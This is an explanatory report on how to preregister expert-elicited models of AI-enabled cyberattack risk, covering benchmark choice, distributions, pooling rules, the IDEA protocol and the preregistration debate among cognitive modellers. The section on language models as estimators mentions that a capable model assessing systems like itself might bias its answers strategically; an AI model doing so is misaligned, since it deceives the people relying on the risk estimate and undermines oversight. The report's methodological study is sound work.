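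> The leak is 1% per attempt. The report will also give the leak at which the estimate reaches the tolerance.

### Benchmarks and the 85% rule

SaferAI's researchers considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 based on real software flaws. Most of the others failed the selection criteria, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on an AI system to mark the answers. The researchers then linked each parameter to whichever of the two seemed more relevant. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although some of the scenarios depend on it.

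The link matters because the experts reacted differently to the two benchmarks. As the tasks got harder, their estimates of AI's effect rose more steeply for parameters linked to BountyBench. This may be because its tasks are more relevant, or because the five that the researchers selected cover a wider range of difficulty. In either case, moving a parameter from Cybench to BountyBench would probably raise the estimate for very capable AI. The effect for weaker AI is harder to predict. A plan could say:

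> For each step, the modeller will use the benchmark with the most tasks that two reviewers independently mark as relevant. If no benchmark has at least five such tasks, the experts will estimate the step without one.

The plan also needs a rule for replacing a benchmark once AI systems can solve nearly all of it.

With ten parameters and five levels of AI ability, one SaferAI scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. To save work, the researchers did not ask experts to estimate AI's effect on steps where attackers without AI already succeeded about 85% of the time or more. They kept those steps at their original probabilities.

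This rule lowers the estimate. Because a probability cannot rise above 100%, ignoring AI's help with one step understates the total by a factor of at most 1/0.85, or 1.18. These factors multiply, so with five such steps the total could be too low by a factor of 2.25. A cut-off of 95% would reduce that to 1.29, but the experts would have to answer more questions.

The two SaferAI papers word the cut-off slightly differently. The methodology paper excludes probabilities "above 85%", and the companion report excludes those of "at least 85%". This probably made little difference, but 85% is the kind of round number that people often give, so a plan should be exact:

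> Experts will not estimate AI's effect on any step with a baseline probability of 0.85 or more.

### Distributions and simulation

When an expert gives only a best guess and a range, the modeller has to choose a distribution that specifies how likely each value in the range is. SaferAI uses Beta distributions for probabilities because they lie between 0 and 1 and can put more weight towards either end. For quantities such as damage, it uses the PERT distribution, which is a Beta distribution rescaled to run from a lowest value a to a highest value b. Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6, where m is the most likely value.

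Murray and colleagues mention lognormal distributions as an alternative for costs. These have no upper limit, so one might expect them to give higher estimates, but the effect depends on which figure the modeller reports. Suppose an expert thinks that the most likely damage is $1.9 million and is 90% sure that it lies between $1 million and $25 million, with a 5% chance on either side. Both distributions can fit this answer:

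| Distribution | Average damage | Damage with a 1% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| PERT | $9.9 million | $33 million |
| Lognormal | $8.1 million | $49 million |

Switching from PERT to lognormal lowers the average by almost a fifth and raises the extreme value by half.

A similar choice is whether the simulation should include chance. SaferAI's simulation varies only the parameters, so the spread of its results reflects the experts' uncertainty about the averages but not the variation due to chance. If the experts were certain of all seven numbers in the toy model, this method would return $6 million every time, even though actual losses would vary from year to year. Attackers would have no success in about 30% of years, and three or more successes, costing at least $15 million, in about 12%.

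A simulation with two loops includes both kinds of uncertainty. The outer loop draws the parameters, and the inner loop uses them to play out individual years. Murray and colleagues list this as a possible extension. Adding the inner loop leaves the expected damage unchanged, but it usually raises the estimated chance of a very bad year. A plan could say:

> For quantities, the modeller will fit a lognormal distribution to each expert's 5th and 95th percentiles. The modeller will then draw 10,000 sets of parameters and simulate 100 years with each set.

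### Starting from the decision

The plan has to state the test as well as the tolerance, because the same model can pass one test and fail another. The toy model gives an expected damage of $6 million a year and a 12% chance of a very bad year. It passes if the people responsible will accept up to $10 million a year in expected damage, but fails if they will accept at most a 10% chance that damage exceeds $10 million in a year.

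In their paper on thresholds, Jackson and colleagues propose building the whole model around such a test. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. The final variable is the threshold, with states such as "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable". The modeller works backwards from it, breaking each part of the threshold, such as the attacker's skill or the degree of automation, into things someone can measure or estimate. When new evidence arrives, the computer updates the probability of every state.

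SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks too, but each follows one kind of attack through to the damage. They are well suited to showing which step to defend. A network built around a threshold is better suited to a yes-or-no decision, because it directly estimates the probability that the risk is intolerable. It also brings structural choices of its own:

- **States.** Someone has to decide where "High" ends and "Intolerable" begins. Raising that boundary makes an intolerable result less likely. Jackson and colleagues regard this as a question for society rather than for statistics, so the plan should name the person or body that set the boundary.
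- **Arrows.** Each extra arrow into a variable multiplies the number of probabilities required. A variable that depends on three others with four states each needs probabilities for 4³ = 64 combinations, and one that depends on five needs them for 1,024. Modellers will therefore want to remove arrows, which lowers the estimate if the missing influences tend to make attacks easier.
- **Feedback.** The arrows cannot form a loop, so a basic network can't show attacks leading to better defences that then discourage attacks. Leaving this out probably raises the estimate over longer periods.
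- **Weight of opinion.** The network can treat an expert's view as equivalent to a certain number of observations. A view worth 50 observations will barely move after ten real incidents, while one worth five will move a lot. More weight keeps the estimate close to where the experts started, whether that was high or low.

Jackson and colleagues also criticise existing company thresholds for relying on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". After seeing the result, a company could interpret such words to fit the decision it preferred. A few developers have been more specific. Magic, for example, set one threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks. A plan could say:

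> "Intolerable" means more than $10 million of damage in a year. The company will not release the system if the model gives this a probability above 10%.

The purpose also determines which simplifications are acceptable. Jackson and colleagues suggest in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a lower bound may be enough to decide which defence to improve first, but that enforcing a threshold may require cautious assumptions and an upper bound. By that standard, a model with no leak and only nine scenarios could show that a risk is too high but not that it is acceptable. The SaferAI researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

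### When to fix a rule instead of a choice

Some choices depend on information the modeller does not have when writing the plan. For example, the modeller cannot name the most relevant benchmark before reviewing the benchmarks. In such cases, the plan can specify the rule for choosing.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman et al.) proposes a protocol that divides the plan into two parts. Researchers usually develop predictive models on one set of data and test them on another. They complete part A before development, stating the research question, the outcome to predict, the data, the measure of success and the methods they will compare theirs with. They can then build and adjust as many models as they like. Before running the test, they complete part B, which records the final model, any earlier contact with the test data, and any changes to part A.

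The type of model goes in part B. Jessica Hullman, who co-wrote the protocol, explains in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* that fixing it earlier could be "needlessly restrictive", because researchers in this field will use whatever type works. This freedom is safe because a model that fits only the data used to build it will perform poorly on the test data.

AI risk models have no such test. Modellers can safely leave a choice open only if they will make it without seeing how it affects the estimate. They already know enough to choose the unit, the combination rules, the leak, the distributions, the simulation method and the tolerance, so the plan should fix these choices. The plan can set rules for choosing the scenarios, splitting the steps and choosing the benchmarks, as long as the modellers apply those rules before seeing the experts' estimates. SaferAI's 85% cut-off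 is a rule of this kind. The baseline probabilities determine which steps it covers, so the modellers can apply it before anyone estimates the effect of AI.

A good rule gives the same result when two people apply it separately. "The most relevant benchmark" does not meet this standard. "The benchmark with the most tasks that both reviewers mark as relevant" comes much closer, although the result still depends on who the reviewers are.

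Hofman and colleagues tried their protocol on six doctoral students who worked on machine learning. In a 90-minute session, each student built a model to predict depression in teenagers from survey data. They had received the data beforehand with the outcomes shuffled, so they could see how common each answer was but not which answers went with depression. A risk modeller can similarly test the calculations with made-up numbers.

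Most students found part A harder than part B, mainly because they had to be specific. Several listed options they might try, and the researchers had to remind them to commit to one. One student forgot to say how to average a score across groups and added this in part B. Another planned to replace missing answers with the mean, later decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept to the plan. This shows that the protocol can hold people to their plan, even to a choice they no longer think is best.

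The researchers also asked the students what they would do if the test result was disappointing. Three described going back to the test data in ways that would make the result unreliable unless they fully reported doing so. All but one saw benefits in the protocol. A study of six people with no comparison group can't show that the protocol improves results, but it suggests that people write vague plans even with a researcher there to help. A template for risk models should therefore require numbers, named methods and rules that others can apply.

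### A one-page plan for the toy model

The modeller completes part A before questioning any experts, and part B before seeing their answers. A separate document covers how to choose and question the experts.

| Part A | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question and unit | Expected economic damage in US dollars from one kind of attack, if every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI system. An attempt is one campaign against one target. |
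| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027. Defenders do not change their methods during the year. |
| Scenarios | This scenario only. The estimate does not cover other attacks. |
| Splitting | Four steps. The modeller will split a step only if two of three reviewers say in writing that they cannot estimate it as a whole, and will not split the parts again. |
| Combination | An attempt by the modelled route succeeds only if every step succeeds. Expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success, including the leak × damage per success. |
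| Dependence | Each probability assumes success at all earlier steps. The other parameters are independent. |
| Unmodelled routes | A leak of 1% per attempt. The report will also give the leak at which the estimate reaches $10 million. |
| Indicators | For each step, the benchmark with the most tasks that two reviewers independently mark as relevant, or none if fewer than five qualify. In a tie, the newer benchmark. No benchmark for the other parameters. Experts estimate every step, however high its probability without AI. |
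| Distributions | Beta for probabilities and lognormal for the rest, fitted to each expert's 5th and 95th percentiles. |
| Simulation | 10,000 sets of parameters, with 100 simulated years for each. Random seed: 2027. |
| Decision | The company may release the system without further safeguards only if the expected damage is below $10 million. The report will also give the chance that damage exceeds $10 million in a year, but this will not affect the decision. |
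| What the modeller already knows | The modeller's own guesses give $6 million without the leak and $7.9 million with it. |

| Part B | Entry |
|---|---|
| Final steps | The wording of each step, with the reviewers' written comments. |
| Chosen benchmarks | The name of each benchmark, and the number of tasks that both reviewers marked as relevant. |
| Answers already seen | The name of anyone who has seen an expert's estimate, and what that person saw. |
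| Changes to part A | Each change, the reason for it, and whether the modeller expects it to raise or lower the estimate. |

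## Fixing how experts are questioned and their answers combined

The one-page plan lists the numbers that the toy model needs, but not who will supply them or how. The elicitation protocol sets out those choices, which can change an estimate substantially. In an earlier study led by Murray, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely criminals would be to succeed in developing malware with help from AI systems of various abilities. The chance without AI was 25%. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) found that the two panels' answers to the same questions differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A modeller with both sets of answers could have reported whichever set gave the result they preferred.

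Before the first expert answers, an elicitation protocol must specify who counts as an expert, the exact wording and order of the questions, the background material, the number of rounds, what feedback the experts see, when the modeller may exclude an answer, and how to pool the remaining answers.

### Choosing the panel

SaferAI's researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts to find the nine who estimated their scenario of a ransomware attack on a small company. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes the nine as a convenience sample, which is normal for a study that demands weeks of work. But many experts have published their views on AI, so a modeller who chooses whom to invite, and when to stop inviting, can partly choose the answers. Modellers should fix the list of candidates and the order of invitations in the protocol, and report how many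 people declined.

According to Hemming, Burgman and colleagues in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, experience, publications and peer recommendations are poor predictors of who will estimate accurately. Past performance on similar questions is a better guide, but modellers rarely have records of it. Hemming and colleagues would admit anyone who can understand the questions to the panel, and they look for variety in background. They aim for 10 to 20 people, although the gains from adding people are small beyond 6 to 12, so SaferAI's nine is a reasonable number.

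People who know both AI and the relevant field well are rare. Jackson and colleagues report a suggestion that generalist forecasters with good track records could partly replace them, along with doubts about whether this would work for highly technical questions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* drew on 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained several hypothetical capabilities. A modeller who weighted everyone equally would give the forecasters about a third of the total weight, so a protocol for a mixed panel has to specify whether to pool the two groups or keep them separate.

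### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI used the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate), a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. IDEA grew out of requests from the Australian government for better decisions on biosecurity. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a test on natural resource management in which pooled answers were almost always better than those of individuals, and discussion improved both. Experts' answers cannot be tested this way for most parameters of an AI risk model.

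In the first step, Investigate, each expert works alone and gives four answers for every parameter:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest

The extremes come first because an expert who starts with a best guess tends to stay close to it. The word "plausible" discourages ranges such as 0% to 100%, which are sure to contain the true value but are useless. A confidence below 50% would mean that the expert thinks the true value is probably outside their own range, which people seldom believe.

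Because experts choose their own confidence, their ranges are not directly comparable. Hemming and colleagues stretch or shrink each range to a common level. If L, B and U are the lowest value, best guess and highest value, C is the expert's confidence and S is the common level, then

new low = B − (B − L) × S/C

new high = B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert says that the third step of the toy model succeeds between 30% and 60% of the time, with a best guess of 50% and 60% confidence in that range. Rescaling to a common confidence level of 90% gives an S/C of 1.5 and widens the range to between 20% and 65%. The protocol has to specify whether the ends of this range are the 5th and 95th percentiles that the toy model's plan requires. It also has to specify whether "best guess" means the most likely value or the average, because IDEA does not. These two values can differ severalfold, as in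 the earlier example of skewed damages.

Advice differs on when to give experts background material. Hemming and colleagues recommend withholding it until experts have given their first answers, because people anchor even on irrelevant numbers. SaferAI's experts received the whole risk model, including past rates and case histories, before they answered anything. That is defensible, since they needed to know the baseline to judge how far AI would change it. Even so, one expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure a third as large.

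How questions are grouped may also matter. SaferAI's experts saw all five benchmark tasks for a parameter at once, and their estimates of total risk rose steadily with task difficulty. Language models that answered the same questions sometimes gave a lower figure for a harder task, which is inconsistent because an AI system that can solve the harder task can also solve the easier one. The researchers suspect that seeing the whole list may have led the human experts to give rising estimates.

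In the second step, Discuss, the experts see one another's answers, usually under codenames, and a facilitator asks what could make the true value higher or lower. The experts do not have to agree. They talk to share evidence and to find out whether they have understood the question differently. In the third step, Estimate, everyone answers again in private. In the last step, Aggregate, the analyst pools the second answers.

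Discussion can bring a panel's average estimate closer to the truth. In one example, experts estimated the density of a starfish species on one reef in Australia's Great Barrier Reef. All but one gave best guesses of 0.5 or less, but a single very high answer pulled the average up to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

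Discussion can also lead an expert to abandon a correct answer. Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with language models playing the experts. One question asked for the average ransom, and the worksheet listed a 30% payment rate and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay. The researchers wanted estimates that started from $550,000, and the human experts understood this. But in each of two simulated panels, four of the five members started from 30% of that amount, or $165,000. In one panel, the only member who had read the question correctly saw the group's average, described itself as an outlier, and cut its answer from $575,000 to $275,000. When Lorenz and Fritz made the wording explicit, all ten simulated experts started within 6% of $550,000.

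To guard against this, Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two specialists, preferably from outside the panel, check the draft questions. The facilitator can also ask panel members how they read a question before showing them the group's average.

The same caution applies to excluding answers. Hemming and colleagues would remove an outlier only if it is clearly wrong, such as a probability above 100%. They ask the expert about apparent slips, such as a proportion entered as a percentage. SaferAI's expert who answered below the baseline may have made a mistake, or may have believed that AI would hinder attackers. Dropping such an answer raises the estimate, so a modeller who knows the total should not decide whether to drop it. It is safer to ask the expert and keep whatever they confirm.

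### Pooling the answers

Suppose that three experts put the probability of a step at 1%, 5% and 30%. Their arithmetic mean is 12% and their median is 5%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are 1/99, 5/95 and 30/70, and the cube root of their product is 0.061. Turning this back into a probability gives 0.061/1.061, or about 5.8%. If the median produces an estimate of $6 million a year, the other rules change it as follows:

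| Pooling rule | Probability of the step | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | $6.0 million |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 5.8% | $6.9 million |
| Arithmetic mean | 12% | $14.4 million |

The experts have not changed their minds, but the estimate has crossed the $10 million tolerance.

The arithmetic mean suits a model of expected damage because, if the three experts are equally likely to be right, the chance that the step succeeds is the average of their answers, 12%. However, one extreme answer can dominate the mean, as happened with the starfish. The median resists extremes but discards information, since it would still be 5% if the third expert had said 90%. The geometric mean of the odds is sensitive to very small probabilities. If the first expert had said 0.01% instead of 1%, it would fall from 5.8% to 1.3%, while the arithmetic mean would barely change.

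The experts' ranges also need a rule for combining them. IDEA studies usually average the experts' low values and, separately, their high values, which can hide disagreement. If one expert's range is 1% to 3% and another's is 30% to 50%, the averaged range is 15.5% to 26.5%, which overlaps neither. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge that tests on a database of 73 expert studies found averaging worse than fitting a distribution to each expert's answers and combining the distributions. They kept averaging because it is simple and participants understand it.

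A less obvious choice is whether to pool the experts' estimates of each parameter before multiplying or to calculate a result for each expert first. Suppose one expert gives two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.1. Pooling each step first gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying first gives 0.81 for one expert and 0.01 for the other, with an average of 0.41. If one expert instead gives 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, pooling first still gives 0.25, but multiplying first gives only 0.09. SaferAI's simulation takes all the parameters in each draw from one randomly chosen expert, which corresponds to multiplying first. That seems the better method, because it never combines one expert's estimate for the first step with another's estimate for the second.

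The modeller could also give some experts more weight. SaferAI's researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. Some did so consistently (a correlation of 0.8) and others hardly at all (0.08). A modeller might reasonably want to give the first kind more weight, but by then would know which experts had given high answers. If weights depend on performance, the protocol has to specify the test questions and the scoring before anyone answers.

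### Whether experts may see the total

The most important decision about feedback is whether experts may see the estimate their answers produce. Suppose an expert gives the toy model's four steps probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Ignoring the 1% leak, the estimate is $12 million a year. An expert who sees that estimate, knows the tolerance and wants the company to release the system can lower the last answer to 0.49, which reduces the estimate to $9.8 million, and nobody could show that the new answer was insincere.

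Suppose another expert gives every step a probability of 0.9. Each answer looks plausible alone, but together they imply 26 successful attacks a year. If the expert expects one or two, at least one answer is wrong, and the expert may never notice without seeing the total.

Particle physicists use blind analysis, in which they conceal or distort the quantity of interest until they have settled how to select and correct the data. For the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, people outside the team set the main clock to a secret frequency. The physicists could do all their checks without knowing the frequency, but they needed it to convert their measurements into the final answer, and they learned it only after agreeing that the analysis was finished.

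Earthquake specialists who assess nuclear sites do the reverse. They follow a process named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published its guidance in 1997. In the more demanding SSHAC studies, experts attend three workshops, the first on the available data, the second on competing interpretations, and the third on feedback. Before the third, the experts draft their models and analysts calculate the resulting hazard. The experts see which of their judgements matter most and what they imply, and then revise them. Reviewers follow the process throughout and examine the reasons for the final choices.

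The difference makes sense because the physicists' data exist independently of their opinions, so they lose little by not seeing the answer. In a seismic study the opinions are part of the data, and an expert may not realise what an opinion implies until somebody does the calculation. The same is true of an AI risk model. But unlike a seismic study, a small AI project may have no standing panel of reviewers, and its experts may well know which answer would allow a release.

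A protocol can get most of the benefit of both methods by using them in turn. The experts complete both IDEA rounds without seeing the total, and the modeller records the result. The experts then see the total and may revise their answers once, giving written reasons. The report includes the total before and after this revision, so readers can see whether the expert who implied 26 attacks made a large, well-explained correction, or whether several experts made small changes that brought the total just below the tolerance.

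Even if the total is hidden, an expert who estimates all seven numbers in the toy model can multiply them on a phone. Asking different people about the damage would prevent this, but Murray and colleagues kept the same group for a whole model, reasoning that estimating some parameters helps people estimate the others.

### A reviewer and three false numbers

Only one specialist reviewed each of SaferAI's baseline models, so the review relies heavily on that person's ability to spot a bad estimate. Murray and colleagues tested this ability by altering three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario and rewriting the reasons given for them to match. They raised the chance that attackers get their code to run from 50% to 85%, raised the chance that they gain an administrator's privileges from 70% to 90%, and cut the chance that they collect the victim's files from 90% to 25%.

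The reviewer objected to all three values, each time in the right direction. He suggested 60% for the first, called the second "a little high", and did not expect the third step to be much of an obstacle. Together, the two inflated values would have more than doubled the attack's estimated chance of success.

The test was easier than ordinary reviewing because Murray and colleagues had warned him that the scenario might contain false values. They published his comments on the three altered numbers, but how strong the result is also depends on how many of the nine genuine ones he criticised. A reviewer who picked three of the twelve numbers at random would have a 0.5% chance of finding all the false ones, and picking six would raise that chance to 9%. A protocol could include a harder version of the test that gives no warning and counts how many genuine numbers the reviewer criticises.

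### Language models as estimators

In place of human experts, SaferAI used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that answered each question as five invented cybersecurity experts. Lorenz and Fritz had another model, GPT-5.1, repeat the human study in 11 minutes for $11. At that price, a modeller could repeat it 100 times for about $1,100 and report only the lowest risk total. The protocol therefore has to specify in advance everything that could differ between runs.

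The choice of model matters most. For an AI system able to solve the hardest benchmark task, Lorenz and Fritz obtained these median answers:

| Who answered | Attackers | Attempts per attacker | Attempts per year (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,400 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 158,000 |

Changing only the language model multiplies the number of attempts by almost 19. The invented profiles matter much less. In the first round, answers differed per question by 2.4 percentage points between profiles on the same model, and by 4.8 points between models given the same profile. After feedback, the gap between profiles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4.

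Writing the prompt also involves choices. SaferAI told the model, "Historically you have been overconfident", and reminded it that errors by an AI assistant make an attack more likely to fail. Both statements are reasonable, but the second would tend to lower the estimates, and another author might have left it out. SaferAI also set the model's "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary, to 1.0. At that setting the same prompt can produce a different number each time, so the protocol needs to state the number of runs and how to combine their results.

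A log should cover every run, including trials and failures. Lorenz and Fritz spent about $1,200 in all, of which about $530 went on the runs they reported and the rest on preliminary and discarded runs. This is ordinary in research, and they disclosed it, but in a risk model a modeller could select a result by choosing which runs to discard. The log should keep the full answers as well as the settings, because companies retire old models and a reviewer may be unable to repeat the run.

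SaferAI's simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, within 6% on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower than the human experts', by up to 70%. These differences compound, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times as high. The language-model estimates of total risk may therefore be too low, according to the companion report. There is no simple correction, because Opus 4.1's estimates of the same quantities were higher than the human experts'.

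The human answers are not a reliable yardstick either. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's answers were within 5 points of one human panel's on average, much closer than the other human panel's were. Lorenz and Fritz also tested language models on questions with known answers, asking them to predict AI agents' scores on cybersecurity benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were wrong by only about 4 to 6 points on average. However, the ranges that the simulated experts called plausible contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Predicting a test score from other test scores is also very different from predicting what criminals will do.

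Jackson and colleagues also raise the problem of circularity, since the estimator is the same kind of system as the one being assessed, and a more capable one might bias its answers strategically. They expect policymakers to trust a language model less than human experts, even if it is equally accurate. Using models from two developers would reveal some of the disagreement between models but would not remove a bias they share. For now, language models seem better suited to checking a human panel than to replacing it.

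### An elicitation protocol for the toy model

| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Experts | Two reviewers list 60 people who have worked on this kind of attack. The modeller invites them in random order until 12 accept, and reports how many declined. |
| Wording | The four IDEA questions for each of the seven parameters. "Best guess" means the most likely value. Two specialists outside the panel check the wording. |
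| Background | Definitions and the chosen benchmark tasks before the first round. Data on past attacks after it. |
| Order | The four steps in sequence, then attackers, attempts and damage. |
| Rounds | Two, with a discussion between them. |
| Feedback | Answers under codenames, one parameter at a time. The experts see the total only after the second round. They may then revise once, with written reasons, and the report gives both totals. The decision uses the later total only if both reviewers accept the reasons. |
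| Exclusion | Impossible values that the expert does not correct, and all answers from anyone who misses the second round. |
| Pooling | Equal weights. Each simulated set of parameters comes from one expert, with ranges adjusted to 90% and their ends used as the 5th and 95th percentiles. |
| Language models | One named version from each of two developers, with fixed prompts, profiles and settings, and 20 runs each. The modeller logs every run and reports the median total for each model. These totals do not affect the decision. |

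## When to stop exploring and lock the plan

Keeping to a plan is worthwhile only if it specifies a sound structure, and few modellers get the structure right at the first attempt. SaferAI's researchers revised their list of scenarios several times. The toy model started with a single route, identical attackers, and defenders who never react. If good structures come from trial and error, a plan written on the first day will lock in a bad one, and a modeller who keeps to it will have to report a poor estimate.

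Cognitive scientists, who build mathematical models of memory, learning and choice, argued about this objection in 2018 and 2019. Unlike risk modellers, they could test their models on people.

### The dispute among cognitive modellers

The argument began at a psychology conference, where the modeller Richard Shiffrin spoke against the general use of preregistration. He argued that most progress comes from unexpected results that scientists explain afterwards. Bayesian Spectacles' *Don't Interfere with my Art*, a blog post by two supporters of preregistration, replied that a researcher who preregisters can still explore and report surprises. It added that a model built by exploring one dataset still has to be tested on another.

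In 2019, Lee and colleagues argued that researchers should register both the models a study compares and the measure used to choose between them. The choice of measure matters because reasonable measures can rank models differently. In an invented example with two models and one dataset, one model's predictions correlated better with the data, while the other's errors were typically smaller. Lee and colleagues also proposed a new kind of journal article, the Registered Modeling Report. Reviewers would judge the models and methods before anyone collected data, and the journal would promise to publish the study if the researchers carried out the plan. For model development, which they accepted was exploratory, they suggested keeping a running log of every change a modeller tries, which they called "postregistration".

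MacEachern and Van Zandt (2019), in *Preregistration of Modeling Exercises May Not Be Useful*, treated the proposal as covering model development too. They predicted that registration would lead researchers to explore less, and less creatively, and so to do more "under-modelling", which means applying a ready-made method without looking closely at the data. They considered under-modelling as big a problem as fitting a model to noise, and thought that requiring researchers to publish their raw data and code would achieve the same aims as registration.

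In *On Testing and Developing Cognitive Models*, Palmeri (2019) considered how registration would have affected his own career. He could imagine registering his comparisons of established models, but he could not think of a time when it would have made sense to register plans for a new one, because the important choices emerged during development, which in one case took a couple of years.

Palmeri also described a prediction he got wrong. He had used one model to predict how people would sort unfamiliar items after learning two categories, but the volunteers produced some common patterns he had not expected. A related model, ALCOVE, which simulates the learning itself, did produce them. To check that ALCOVE could not produce just any pattern, he and a colleague ran tens of thousands of simulations with different settings, and the patterns appeared under most settings. Palmeri argued that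 recording the wrong prediction in advance would not have made this success any less real.

In their reply, *Robust Diversity in Cognitive Science*, Vandekerckhove, White and colleagues (2019) said that they explored all the time and didn't want to stop anyone else from doing so. They discussed a study of ozone data, co-written by MacEachern, that MacEachern and Van Zandt had offered as an example of creative, unpredictable modelling. Three analysts each used their own judgement to build a model from a small dataset. They gave a neutral third party a detailed description of their strategy and model before the models were tested on a larger dataset. Vandekerckhove and colleagues considered this effectively a Registered Modeling Report.

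Crüwell and Evans (2021), in *Preregistration in diverse contexts*, thought the debate had been too abstract and wrote a template. They distinguished between developing a model, evaluating it, comparing it with others, and applying an existing model as a measuring tool. Their template covers only the last, and they agreed that development is poorly suited to preregistration. Researchers use the template to specify the exact version of the model, the method for estimating its parameters and the robustness checks. Crüwell and Evans recommended using the word "only" repeatedly, since a researcher who lists three checks has not ruled out a fourth. Preregistration was still rare in this kind of work, and some of the plans they found described only the general modelling approach.

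By then the two sides agreed more than it had seemed. Hardly anyone wanted to hold modellers to a plan while they were still inventing a model. The two sides still disagreed about how much of the process to record and how much a later test would benefit from a plan.

### What carries over to a risk model

Palmeri's point about new models applies fully to the first risk model of a harm, but much less when a team reuses that model. For example, if a team reuses a model of ransomware attacks to assess a newer AI system, the structure already exists, so fixing it in advance has little downside.

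The supporters' main answer, to explore first and then test on new data, fails for most risk models. Experts supply new numbers after the lock, but these are inputs to the model and can't show that the builder forgot a route. Locking is therefore less useful to a risk modeller than to a psychologist.

Yet the lack of data also weakens Palmeri's defence of late changes. The volunteers' answers and the simulations supported ALCOVE, whenever he turned to it. A modeller who sees $19.3 million and then adds defenders to the model has no such evidence for the change. Readers can judge it only by the modeller's reasons and the order of events, so the order matters more than it does in psychology.

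Risk modellers can explore before the experts give any estimates. A cognitive modeller learns that a model is wrong by comparing it with data, but a risk modeller learns it from incident reports, from a specialist who points out that attackers usually skip the third step, or from arithmetic that gives absurd results. So the objection is a good reason to explore for a long time before locking the plan, but not to collect the experts' estimates first. The panel may still notice a missing step during its discussion, and the plan needs a procedure for that.

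The worry about under-modelling is harder to answer, because a builder who has to commit in public may prefer a simple structure that is easy to defend. In the toy model, treating all attackers as equally skilled simplifies the structure but cuts the estimate from $19.3 million to $6 million. Reviewers should therefore spend more time looking for what the plan leaves out than checking what it includes.

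Publishing the data and code would also help, because anyone could then recalculate the total with different rules. But it cannot replace a plan, since the experts' answers fit only the original steps. Crüwell and Evans suggest that posting well-documented code before the analysis could serve as a minimal preregistration. This suits a risk model unusually well, since the code contains the combination rules, the distributions and the simulation, though not the wording of the questions or the reasons for leaving something out.

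Palmeri doubted that anyone needs a public record of every hunch and dead end: "Raw thoughts are not raw data." A risk modeller can keep a much shorter log, with one line for each structure whose total somebody calculated, giving the date, the total and the reason for keeping or dropping the structure. The log can omit ideas that nobody put numbers into.

### From exploring to locking

This suggests the following order of work:

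1. Explore freely, and log every total.
2. Run the structure on placeholder numbers.
3. Invite outside criticism and revise.
4. Lock the plan, the code and the elicitation protocol.
5. Question the experts.

Exploration goes better when modellers know at the start how the model might grow. In *Toward a principled Bayesian workflow in cognitive science*, Schad, Betancourt and Vasishth (2019) advise them to begin by describing an initial model, which contains only what the question requires, and an "aspirational" model, which contains everything they would include if time, data and computing power were unlimited. When the final model is hard to foresee, they suggest registering the initial model and the principles for expanding it. For the toy model, the initial version has four steps and identical attackers, and the aspirational version adds differences in skill, a second route and defenders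 who learn. One principle for expanding it might be to add each feature only if reviewers can name a real incident in which it mattered.

The trial on placeholder numbers can expose gaps in the model's structure as well as programming errors. According to *Why I like preregistration and it's not about p-hacking* (2025), a good preregistration requires researchers to simulate fake data, which forces them to propose a full model of the process they are studying. Similarly, a risk modeller who has to make the code run may discover that nobody decided what happens when two routes succeed at once.

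The toy model's plan includes a 1% leak. With 40 attempts a year and $5 million of damage per success, three trials have answers that anyone can check by hand:

| Placeholder numbers | Expected damage per year | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every step always succeeds | $200 million | All 40 attempts do damage |
| One step never succeeds | $2 million | Only the leak remains |
| Every step succeeds half the time | $14.4 million | 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, or about 0.072 with the leak |

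A modeller can also test whether the structure has settled the decision in advance by drawing each step's probability at random between 0 and 1. The four-step model exceeds the $10 million tolerance in about 40% of draws, while a nine-step version exceeds it in fewer than 1%. This exaggerates the difference, because experts would give higher probabilities to smaller steps. Still, if a structure stays within the tolerance with almost any numbers, the modeller should explain why it has so many steps. Schad and colleagues recommend a similar test, called a prior predictive check, in which the modeller simulates results before seeing any data and compares them with what specialists know.

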